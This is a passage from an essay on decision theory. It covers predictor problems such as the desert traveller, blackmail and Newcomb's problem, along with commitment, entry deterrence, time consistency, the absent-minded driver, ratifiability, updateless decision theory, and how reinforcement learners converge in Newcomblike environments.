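*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes the same difficulty in terms of logic. A driver who predicts perfectly never gives a lift to someone who would not pay. Supposing that such a person is in town therefore contradicts the problem description, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

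Suppose we assign a value x to refusing in town. Switching from paying to refusing then has a conditional gain of x − 990 and a reweighting effect of −x, which add up to −990 whatever x is. So x can't affect which policy is better in advance, but it determines whether refusing is better after every observation. There are three main ways to choose x.

**Small errors.** *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes a driver who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if the number is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. A refuser then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching town and keeping the money, so x is 1,000. The conditional gain is 10, as with a fallible driver, and the total change is −989.9.

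The result depends on who makes the errors. Suppose instead that the driver makes none, but one in 10,000 of the people who mean to keep their money will absent-mindedly hand it over. The driver foresees this and picks those people up. Everyone in town who meant to refuse then pays, so x is 990 and refusing has no advantage there.

Small prediction errors can also change which policy is best. In *mechanical blackmail*, another problem from *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she never makes a mistake, a refuser loses nothing and a payer loses $1,000. If she wrongly targets 0.09 per cent of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and is still better. At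 0.11 per cent, it costs $1,100, and paying is better. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* raises the general objection that an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from one who very rarely errs.

Another option is causal supposition, which asks what would happen if someone put the traveller in town and he then kept his money. The answer is 1,000, and it requires no assumption about error rates. But this supposes that a driver who predicts perfectly has made a mistake. *Functional Decision Theory* makes the same objection to CDT in XOR blackmail. A follower of CDT who has refused to pay would say that, had she paid, she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, which would break the predictor's rule for sending the letter.

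Causal supposition is also a poor substitute for conditional probability when the conditional probability is defined. If someone forced the predictor to send the letter, its arrival would not be evidence for or against termites. Paying would then be worth −$11,000 and refusing −$10,000, instead of the −$1,000 and −$1,000,000 in the table above.

**Stipulation.** *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* favours treating a policy as a list of responses to inputs. A traveller who would refuse to pay cannot be in town, but one can still ask how his decision procedure would respond to the input "you are in town". The driver predicts that response, so the prediction makes sense for every policy. This determines the observation probabilities but not x. To get x, one has to add a payoff to the problem description, and the natural choice is 1,000 for anyone who is in town with his money.

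Actions with probability zero cause a similar problem for claim A under EDT. The EDT formula in *Functional Decision Theory* leaves such actions out of the comparison. An agent who is certain that she will take $1 instead of $100 then has only one option, so she takes the $1. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability.

A positive probability may not be enough. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which a cosmic ray very occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what she would have done, after which she needs a medical check-up costing $1,000. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is strong evidence that a ray has struck her. By EDT's standard, taking the $100 is worth about 100 − 1,000 = −$900, so she takes the $1, which satisfies claim A. As with the driver, the answer depends on which rare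 accident makes the unlikely event possible.

### What changes in each case

The table below sorts the cases by what happens when the agent switches to the policy of taking the best action after each observation. "Payoffs elsewhere" means the value of her situation after one observation when she has changed only her plan for another. The predictors in the desert, transparent-box and mechanical blackmail cases are slightly fallible so that every value is defined.

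| Case | Change of policy | Observation probabilities | Payoffs elsewhere | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and forecast | From always carrying it to following the forecast | Same | Same | Followers of EDT and CDT |
| Traveller in the desert | From paying to not paying | Change | Same | Followers of EDT and CDT |
| Two transparent boxes | From one box to both | Change | Same | Followers of EDT and CDT |
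| Mechanical blackmail | From refusing to paying | Change | Same | Followers of EDT and CDT |
| Counterfactual mugging | From paying to refusing | Same | Change | Followers of EDT and CDT |
| Matching choices after a coin toss | From $20 to $10 | Same | Change | Anyone who expects to take $10 after the other result |
| XOR blackmail | From refusing to paying | Change | Change | Followers of EDT only |

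## Promises and threats that other people anticipate

The predictors in the desert and the transparent-box game foresee people's actions unusually well. Business rivals predict each other less accurately, but they still act on their expectations, which is enough to produce the same kind of loss.

### An entry game

Suppose a firm, the *incumbent*, is the only seller in its market. It earns 10 if no rival enters. If a rival enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market, which earns 4, or fight it with a price war, which earns 1. Rivals enter 90 per cent of the time if they expect the incumbent to accommodate, and 10 per cent of the time if they expect a fight.

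| Policy | Probability of entry | Value given entry | Value given no entry | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Accommodate | 0.9 | 4 | 10 | 4.6 |

Accommodating is better than fighting by 3 if a rival enters and makes no difference if none does. The conditional gain from switching from fighting to accommodating is therefore 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3. But the switch also raises the probability of entry from 0.1 to 0.9, so the reweighting effect is (0.9 − 0.1) × 4 + (0.1 − 0.9) × 10 = −4.8. Overall, the switch lowers the incumbent's expected utility by 4.5.

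Fighting can be the better policy even if rivals respond much less strongly than this. Suppose they enter with probability p against an incumbent that fights and q against one that accommodates. The expected payoff is then 10 − 9p from fighting and 10 − 6q from accommodating, so fighting is better whenever p is less than two thirds of q. For example, if q is 0.9, fighting is better when p is below 0.6.

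The incumbent's policy affects entry only through what rivals expect. If they wrongly expected a fight, the incumbent could accommodate the few who entered and average 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. It would then keep the conditional gain of 0.3 and avoid the reweighting effect. Rivals know the incumbent has this incentive, so they have good reason to doubt it if it merely says it will fight.

### Commitment

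A threat is *credible* if the person making it would have reason to carry it out if it failed to deter. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied threats that are not credible. A person has no reason to carry out such a threat, before or after the event, but may have good reason to bind himself to do so. Schelling called this *commitment*, a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice.

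One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than he thinks the house is worth. A seller who knows about the bet must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The incumbent could sign a similar contract that makes it forfeit 4 if it accommodates a rival. Accommodating would then earn 0 and fighting would earn 1, so fighting would be the best action after entry as well as the best policy in advance. Before rivals decide, such a contract is worth up to 4.5 to the incumbent, and the incumbent never has to pay the forfeit.

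To deter a rival, an incumbent must commit to a policy rather than a single action. Schelling argues that deterrence in general requires the threatener to bind himself to a choice that depends on what the other side does. An incumbent that started a price war whether or not a rival entered the market would destroy the profits it was trying to protect.

Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. Like the stranded traveller, he suffers because he cannot commit himself. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

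Businesses can solve this problem more easily with contract law. A company may not want to be sued, but it would find it hard to borrow if its creditors could never sue it. If the traveller and the driver could sign an enforceable contract, and breaking it would cost the traveller more than 10, he would pay in town and the driver could pick him up expecting to be paid.

### Subgame perfection

Game theorists would expect an incumbent without such a contract to accommodate. They start from *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Suppose a rival gets 2 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, −1 if it enters and the incumbent fights, and 0 if it stays out. The game then has one equilibrium in which the incumbent would accommodate and the rival enters, and another in which the incumbent would fight and the rival stays out.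 In the second, planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff because no rival enters.

According to Econlib, Reinhard Selten introduced *subgame perfection* in 1965 to remove unreasonable equilibria like the second one. A *subgame* is the remainder of a game from a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' policies form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In the subgame after entry, only the incumbent moves, and it earns 4 by accommodating and 1 by fighting, so a plan to fight cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

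The usual way to find such an equilibrium is *backward induction*, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. In the entry game, this means assuming that the incumbent chooses the best action for each observation and that rivals foresee its choice. With the original entry rates, rivals enter 90 per cent of the time and the incumbent averages 4.6. The forfeit contract changes the payoffs in the subgame after entry, so backward induction then leads the incumbent to fight, and it averages 9.1 before the cost of the contract.

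Suppose the incumbent has branches in 20 towns, and a different rival in each town decides in turn whether to enter. A fight costs the incumbent 3, and scaring away a rival gains it 6, so fighting the first few rivals looks sensible. But in the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the incumbent will accommodate. A fight in the nineteenth town cannot change this, so the incumbent will accommodate there too, and the same argument applies back to the first town. Selten himself, in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), called the conflict between this conclusion and plausible behaviour disturbing.

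The argument depends on rivals being completely certain about the incumbent. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, instead assume that rivals assign a small probability to the incumbent following a rule of always fighting. If it shared the market even once, they would know that it did not follow this rule, and more of them would enter. The incumbent therefore fights early rivals to protect its reputation, and shares the market only when few towns remain. As the probability that rivals assign to the rule approaches zero, the threat still deters some of them, while the probability of an actual fight also approaches zero.

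There is some evidence of such behaviour. Milgrom and Roberts cite government studies from the early twentieth century which found that shipping companies had used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They add that it is difficult to tell whether the companies were trying to deter later entrants.

Reputation removes the conflict by adding later profits to the value of fighting now, which makes fighting the best action after entry. It can't help an incumbent that faces only one rival, or a traveller who will never need another lift.

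### Rules and discretion

A government can face the same problem even if it wants only what its citizens want. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with costly dams and levees. People who foresee this build their houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees. If they were sure the government would leave them unprotected, they would live somewhere else.

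Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if the government's choice in each period is the best one given what has already happened and given that it will choose in the same way later. They contrast this kind of *discretion* with following a rule. Under discretion, the government considers the whole future, but it ignores how people's expectations of its present choice influenced their earlier decisions, because those decisions have already been made when it chooses.

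Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its natural rate when inflation is higher than people expected. They leave the numbers general, but suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent, so that

u = 5 + e − x

where u is unemployment, x is inflation and e is the inflation that people expected, all in percentage points. Let the cost to society be u + x²/4. For any fixed e, the government minimizes this cost by choosing x = 2. The costs of 2 per cent inflation and of stable prices are as follows:

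| | Cost if people expect 0 | Cost if people expect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Inflation of 2 | 4 | 6 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government's loss is lower by 1 if it chooses inflation of 2 per cent instead of stable prices. But people who understand how the government chooses will expect 2 per cent, and the loss will be 6. If the government had to keep prices stable and people knew this, the loss would be only 5. Unemployment is 5 per cent either way, so discretion raises inflation without reducing unemployment. If expected inflation is treated as the observation, switching from the rule to discretion has a conditional gain of 1 and a reweighting effect of −2, for a net change of −1.

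Kydland and Prescott stress that people need not predict policy perfectly. Suppose that expected inflation rose by only half a point for every point of inflation the government planned. The cost would then be 5 − x/2 + x²/4, which is lowest at x = 1, so 2 per cent would still be too high.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that set a tax credit for business investment. The government estimated how firms invested, chose the best credit for that behaviour, and did this again after firms adjusted to the new policy. In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy more stable, but the government eventually settled on a policy that was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, economic fluctuations grew with every round. They acknowledged that their models were far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations, so the simulations show that these outcomes are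 possible but don't establish how common they are.

Economists call this the *time-consistency problem*, and it is a major topic in the background paper for the Nobel Prize (2004) that Kydland and Prescott shared. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem was surprising because it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's goals conflict. The remedy is again commitment. Kydland and Prescott suggest, for example, that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would make it almost impossible to adjust policy to current conditions.

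### When being informed does harm

In games, a player can also lose because others know that she has information. Used-car dealers know which of their cars are bad, and buyers know that the dealers have this information. Buyers may therefore refuse to buy, which hurts the dealers too. Wheeler uses this example, from the economist George Akerlof, to introduce a small game devised by Martin Osborne.

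There are two equally likely states of the world. Player 1 chooses T or B without knowing the state. At the same time, Player 2 chooses a safe action, L, or one of two risky actions, of which one is right in the first state and the other is right in the second. Osborne's payoffs include a number that can vary, and with one choice of it they are as follows, with Player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 plays safe | Player 2 takes the right risk | Player 2 takes the wrong risk |
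|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses T | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, a risky action is right half the time. It gives Player 2 an average of 0.375 if Player 1 chooses T and 1.5 if Player 1 chooses B, so playing safe is better in both cases. Player 1 expects this and chooses B, and each player gets 2.

Now suppose that Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows this. Taking the right risk is better for her whatever Player 1 does, by 0.25 if he chooses T and by 1 if he chooses B. Player 1 would get nothing from B, so he chooses T. The information would have raised Player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 if he had stayed with B, but his switch to T reduces it to 0.75.

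In the entry game, the incumbent always sees whether a rival has entered, and rivals respond to its policy. Here, Player 1 responds to the news that Player 2 is informed. The two states also remain equally likely, so the information hurts Player 2 by lowering her payoff after both observations, not by making the worse one more likely.

The two effects are still related, since Player 2's information matters to Player 1 only because of how she will use it. If she could visibly commit to playing safe, he would choose B and she would get 2 despite being informed. Without such a commitment, she can still ignore what she has learned, as Savage said, but Player 1 has no reason to expect that she will.

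Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to drawing conclusions by comparing the equilibria of two different games. He argues that the comparison should take place within one larger game, and proves that a player cannot then be worse off if only her own information improves. Suppose Player 2 learns the state with probability 0.1 and Player 1 never finds out whether she has. Player 1 still chooses B, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Player 2 then gets 2 if uninformed and 3 if informed. The harm in Osborne's game thus comes from the change in what Player 1 knows about her, and the theorem that free information cannot hurt does not cover that change.

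Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) note in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* that receiving information can't harm Player 2 in a *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Her equilibrium payoff in such a game is the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does, and she can keep that guarantee by ignoring the information. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) show in *'I Don't Want to Know!'* that information can have almost any effect in other games. It can help both players, harm both, or help only the player who does not receive it.

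### When it is too late to bind oneself

In the entry game and on the flood plain, policy affects observations through ordinary causation, and the remedy is undisputed. Under both EDT and CDT, the incumbent should sign the forfeit contract before rivals decide, because signing it keeps rivals away and is also evidence that they will stay away.

But this remedy is often unavailable. Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. Even his house buyer's bet can fail, because the seller might pay the third party to cancel it.

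An incumbent that has made no binding commitment and finds a rival in its market must still choose between a payoff of 4 and a payoff of 1. Kydland and Prescott write of governments in this position that "it is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently". Yet the rival may well have entered because it expected the incumbent to choose the payoff of 4. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent in this position should carry out the plan that would have been best in advance.

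## When observation-by-observation choice can find the best policy

The traveller who has reached town compares what he would have after paying with what he would have after refusing, and he refuses. He could instead compare how each action, as part of his policy, changes the expected utility he had before anyone stopped for him. He would still be choosing for one observation, without drawing up a complete plan. This method leads to the policy that is best in advance in some problems but not in others.

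### Counting both effects

Suppose an agent takes a certain action with probability p after one observation, and the rest of her policy stays fixed. By the law of total expectation, V(π) is a sum of products, so the product rule of calculus gives its slope:

dV/dp = Σₒ P(o | π) × dV(π | o)/dp + Σₒ dP(o | π)/dp × V(π | o)

The slope is the rate at which expected utility changes as the action becomes more likely. The first sum is the conditional gain from a very small change in p, and the second is the reweighting effect. The corrected rule makes the action more likely when the slope is positive and less likely when it is negative. Observation-by-observation choice uses only the term in the first sum for the observation the agent has made.

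Suppose the traveller would pay with probability p, and his chance of rescue rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 as p rises from 0 to 1. Then

V = (0.1 + 0.8p)(1,000 − 10p) = 100 + 799p − 8p²

dV/dp = −(1 + 8p) + (800 − 8p) = 799 − 16p

The first bracket in the slope is the cost of paying in town, and the second is the gain from a better chance of rescue. The slope stays positive, falling from 799 to 783 as p goes from 0 to 1. He therefore does better by raising p whatever its current value, so the rule leads him to pay with certainty.

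The same rule works in the two problems with cross effects. In counterfactual mugging, if the expected prize is proportional to p, the payment after heads contributes −50 to the slope and the prize after tails contributes 5,000, so the agent should pay. In XOR blackmail with a perfect predictor, V = −10,000 − 990p, so the homeowner should refuse.

To apply the rule in town, the traveller must still use the probabilities he had in the desert, because the second sum is zero given what he now knows.

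### When an action's value depends on how often the agent takes it

The traveller does not need to know his own p, because the slope is positive everywhere. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the agent does need to know it. She can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for a reward of 1. The monster is prepared with the same probability as she has of fighting, and if it is prepared she gets nothing. If she fights with probability p,

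V = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The slope is 0.5 − 2p, which is zero at p = 1/4. Fighting a quarter of the time gives an expected utility of 0.5625, compared with 0.5 for never fighting and 0 for always fighting.

At p = 1/4 the agent wins three fights in four, so a fight is worth 0.75 on average, against 0.5 for playing safe. If she looked only at these figures, she would fight more often. But the monster would then be prepared more often, and for a very small increase in fighting, this loss would cancel the gain from the extra fights. If she kept fighting more often until the two actions were equally good, she would fight half the time and have an expected utility of 0.5, the same as if she never fought.

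An agent can find the peak by estimating her own p, working out the slope there, and adjusting p a little at a time. Diffractor also suggests a shortcut, in which she always fights if she estimates that p is below 1/4 and always plays safe if she estimates that it is above. If her forecasts of her own behaviour are accurate over many games, they settle near 1/4, and she fights about a quarter of the time without randomizing. The shortcut fails if the monster can forecast individual fights better than she can, because it will then be ready for every fight.

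### Choices that have to fit together

Small adjustments can also end at a policy that is far from the best. Suppose an agent will see either a red card or a green one and must answer A or B. A predictor works out what she would have answered to the other card, and her reward depends on both answers:

| | Would answer A to green | Would answer B to green |
|---|---|---|
| **Would answer A to red** | 5 | 0 |
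| **Would answer B to red** | 0 | 10 |

An agent who would answer A to both cards gets 5. If she changes either answer alone, she gets nothing, so no single change improves her policy, although answering B to both would get her 10. The earlier game in which an agent asks for $10 or $20 after a coin toss has the same structure.

Randomizing does not help her reach the better policy of always answering B. If she answers B to red with probability p and to green with probability q, her expected reward is V = 10pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q), and its slope in p is 15q − 5. She therefore gains by answering B to red more often only if q is already above 1/3. If she raises both probabilities equally from 0, her expected reward first falls from 5, reaching 4.15 at p = q = 0.1, and does not exceed 5 until both probabilities exceed 2/3.

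*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a similar failure that involves no predictor. An agent moves twice and forgets her first move before making the second. The paper contrasts this with problems in which the agent remembers everything she has known and done. In those problems, her policy is the best one if she cannot do better by changing her action at any single decision point, so textbooks can solve them one decision at a time.

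The first version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory ran into this difficulty. An agent who received an input looked for the best output for that input by considering what would follow if her decision procedure gave each possible output. In a comment on *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, Wei Dai recalls assuming that the best overall policy would somehow emerge from these separate choices.

Choosing an action for each card separately can find the best policy if the agent reasons that the same procedure answers both cards, so her answers will match, and that two Bs are better than two As. This reasoning fails in Wei Dai's counterexample, where two identical agents receive different inputs and succeed only if their outputs differ. Neither can achieve this by assuming that the other will do whatever she does. In the revised theory, each agent first finds the best complete mapping from inputs to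 outputs, such as A for the first input and B for the second, and then gives the output it assigns to her own input.

A defender of the original version pointed out that it would succeed if the agents had suitable beliefs about each other's outputs. A critic called this cheating, because whoever supplied those beliefs had already chosen the policy.

Comparing whole policies finds the best one but can take an enormous amount of computation. An agent that acts ten times, making one of two possible observations between consecutive actions, has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations to plan for. With two actions available in each, there are 2^1,023 possible policies, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* adds that no general shortcut exists, because for any policy one can imagine an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other. A faster method therefore has to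 assume something about the environment.

### Local affineness

Diffractor's proposal is to assume *local affineness*. A function is affine if it is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. An environment is locally affine if, in every situation, the probability of the next observation is an affine function of the agent's action probabilities in all the situations she might face:

P(next observation is o) = c + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

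Here pᵢ is the probability that she takes a particular one of the two actions in situation i, and the weight wᵢ measures how much her choice in that situation influences this observation. In the desert, the chance of rescue is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability that she pays in town, so the weight on paying is 0.8.

Because the weights are constants, the agent can describe how one choice affects the observation's probability without specifying the rest of her policy. The environment also takes far fewer numbers to describe. With 20 situations and two actions in each, there are 1,048,576 policies even if the agent never randomizes, and in general the observation could have a different probability under each. An affine formula specifies all of these probabilities with 21 numbers.

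The total influence is also limited, provided that the formula gives a probability between 0 and 1 for every policy. The observation is most likely when the agent takes the action wherever its weight is positive and avoids it wherever the weight is negative, and least likely when she does the opposite. The difference between these two probabilities is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so that sum cannot exceed 1. If 100 situations influence an observation, their average influence is at most 0.01. This excludes an environment that punishes every departure from one exact policy, because each of the 100 choices could then determine the outcome by itself.

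Many environments that are not affine are approximately affine near a given policy. An agent can replace any smooth curve with its tangent there, which is accurate for small changes in policy but may be useless for large ones. For example, the earlier predictor who goes by the majority of three samples predicts one box with probability 3q² − 2q³, where q is the agent's own probability of taking one box. The tangent at q = 0.5 has a slope of 1.5, so at q = 1 it gives 1.25, which is too large to be a probability.

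Even when local affineness holds exactly, choosing an action separately for each observation can miss the best policy, because the condition concerns the probability of each observation, not expected utility. In the Surprise Game, the probability of a fight is p and the probability that the monster is unprepared is 1 − p. Both are affine, but winning requires a fight and an unprepared monster. The agent must therefore multiply the probabilities, and the product, p(1 − p), contains p². The two-card example also satisfies local affineness. For an agent who has answered B to red, the probability that her other answer matches is q, but her expected reward contains the product pq.

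Separate choices always find the best policy if V is affine in all the action probabilities. The sign of each weight then determines the best action at that observation, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, as set out above, both satisfy this stronger condition. The desert case does not, because of the term −8p², but that term is too small to change the sign of the slope.

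### The absent-minded driver

An agent might also reach the best policy by keeping her ordinary rule of choice and revising her beliefs about where she is. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example shows how. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second motorway exit leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

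If he continues at each junction with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

V = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the policy is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, always exiting is worth 0, and tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25.

Suppose the driver cannot randomize and has sensibly planned never to exit. When he reaches a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he can expect from the motel. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach a junction. But if he does decide to exit, he would have done so at the first junction, so he must be there now, where exiting is worth 0.

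Piccione and Rubinstein also examine the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. In 300 trips, he would arrive at the first junction 300 times and at the second 200 times. Of his 500 arrivals, 3/5 are at the first junction and 2/5 at the second. If he uses these figures as his beliefs, and assumes that he will follow the plan at any other junction, the two actions compare as follows:

- **Exit now:** 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
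- **Continue now:** 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

He has no reason to depart from the plan.

He gets a different answer if he assumes that his current decision will also apply at the other junction. If he believes he is at the first junction with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5, he would then want to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only plan he would not want to revise under this assumption is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. When he reasons this way, he counts the second junction twice, once when he imagines being there and again when he imagines being at the first junction and deciding for both.

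Piccione and Rubinstein thought both ways of reasoning had some appeal but neither was valid in every case. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but that this difference involves no paradox or inconsistency.

Whether the plan and the action agree also depends on the driver's beliefs. Suppose he assigns each complete trip its probability and divides that probability equally among the junctions on the trip. He then gives the first junction 2/3 and the second 1/3. Exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the best plan.

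These beliefs can also lose him money. Suppose a coin toss sends him down a road with one junction or a road with two. The junctions all look alike, and he never exits. At each junction, he thinks he is on the one-junction road with probability 1/2, and someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on that road and loses $1 if he is not. He always accepts, so he wins $1.10 on half of his trips and loses $2 on the other half, an average loss of $0.45 per trip.

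A follower of EDT can use such beliefs safely in the original problem if she treats her choice as evidence of what she does at both junctions. She then counts both junctions on a long trip but gives each half the weight, and the two adjustments cancel out. She therefore compares values of 4p − 3p², as she would in the bar.

### From forgetful drivers to predictors

The driver's two figures of 1.6 agree for a general reason. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that the agent is in situation s. If every situation looks the same to her and p is her probability of taking action a instead of b, then

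dV/dp = Σₛ N(s) × [value of a in s − value of b in s]

where each value assumes that she follows her policy on every other occasion. For the driver, this is 1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6p, as before. If her belief that she is in situation s is proportional to N(s), her comparison of the two actions has the same sign as the slope. So if one action seemed better to her, she could have raised V by planning to take it more often, and her policy was not the best in advance.

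A policy is *ratifiable* if each of its actions is best assuming the agent follows that policy. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in problems like the driver's, every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable with these beliefs. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved the same for a general class of problems in which the agent responds only to its present observation. The class includes versions of counterfactual mugging and the transparent Newcomb problem in which the predictor runs a copy of the agent. The converse is false, since answering A to both cards can be ratifiable without being best.

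The traveller in the desert fits this model if the driver who might rescue him simulates him with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. His chance of rescue is then 0.8p + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.8p. Suppose he always pays. On average there are 0.9 real travellers in town and 0.8 simulated ones who believe they are in town, so he thinks he is real with probability 9/17 and simulated with probability 8/17. Paying costs him 10 if he is real, but if he is simulated it causes the driver to rescue the real traveller, which is worth 990. Paying is therefore better by 8/17 × 990 − 9/17 × 10, or about 461.

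He reaches this conclusion by ordinary causal reasoning, but only if he takes seriously the possibility that he is a process in the driver's head and would, in that case, care what happens to the man in the desert.

Not every predictor runs simulations. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask how widely the method applies. They describe each predictor, twin or other part of the world by a *dependence function*, which gives its action probabilities for each set of action probabilities the agent might have. Their results depend on the shape of this function:

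| Dependence function | Can suitable beliefs make the best policy acceptable to CDT? |
|---|---|
| A polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients | Yes. A fixed number of simulations reproduces the function exactly. |
| Continuous | In the limit. With more and more simulations, some acceptable policies approach the best ones. |
| Differentiable | Yes. The agent can weight each part of the world by how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy. |
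| Discontinuous | Not always. |

The function 4p(1 − p) is a polynomial, but a predictor cannot implement it exactly by simulating the agent. It equals 1 at p = 1/2, so the predictor would have to respond the same way every time there. But an agent who tosses a coin might choose the same action in every simulation. The predictor would then see exactly what she sees when p is 0 or 1, where the function equals 0. The third row of the table still covers the function because it is differentiable.

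For differentiable functions, the ratifiable policies are exactly those from which no small shift towards any action raises V. They include the best policy but can also include the worst. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, identical twins Dorothea and Theodora each choose whether to testify against the other. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does.

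Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will stay silent on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. She can picture Theodora as running three simulations of her and following the majority five times in six. Three policies are then ratifiable:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

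The last policy is the best and the middle one is the worst of all possible policies. The slope is zero at both, so a follower of CDT who has the worst policy has no reason to change it. When there are several possible observations, Cooper and colleagues apply the method to each one while holding the rest of the policy fixed, so two As remain acceptable in the card problem.

A different difficulty arises when outcomes depend discontinuously on the policy. Suppose Newcomb's predictor puts the million in the opaque box if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 0.9, and otherwise leaves it empty. The best policy is to take one box with probability exactly 0.9, which is worth $1,000,100. A follower of CDT can accept this policy only if she is indifferent between the two acts. She might be indifferent if she thinks she is probably real but has a small chance of being the predictor's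 simulation. But if the visible box held $2,000 instead of $1,000, the best probability would still be 0.9, and the same beliefs would no longer make her indifferent.

Cooper and colleagues require that an agent's beliefs about where she is stay the same when the payoffs change. She must also give some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to situations that never occur. They prove that in at least one problem with discontinuous dependence, no such beliefs make the best policy acceptable. Their positive results also require the choices to be randomized independently, as Theodora's two choices are.

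### What learning agents converge to

So far, the agent has known how the world responds to her policy. A learning program usually has to learn this from its rewards. In *value-based reinforcement learning*, the program keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action in each state, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) studies reinforcement learning programs when rewards and observations can depend on the policy as well as on the action. One of its environments is a version of Newcomb's problem. The visible box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the program's current probability of taking only the opaque box.

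| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more. As the program learns this, it takes both boxes more often, and the rewards for both actions fall. Its estimates can be accurate at each stage, yet it moves from the best policy towards the worst.

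Bell and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose a program's policy converges, the program in the limit takes only actions with the highest estimates, and those estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. Then that policy is ratifiable in every state the program keeps visiting. Otherwise, some action it uses would earn less than an alternative, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the program would change its policy. The program compares rewards under its current policy, ignoring any effect of an action on the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable in this sense. In the Surprise Game, the only ratifiable policy is to fight half the time, which is worth 0.5 instead of 0.5625.

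The theorem also applies to a program in the traveller's place. If the program keeps trying both actions in town and its policy converges, the policy must converge to refusing, and the driver will then rarely rescue the program.

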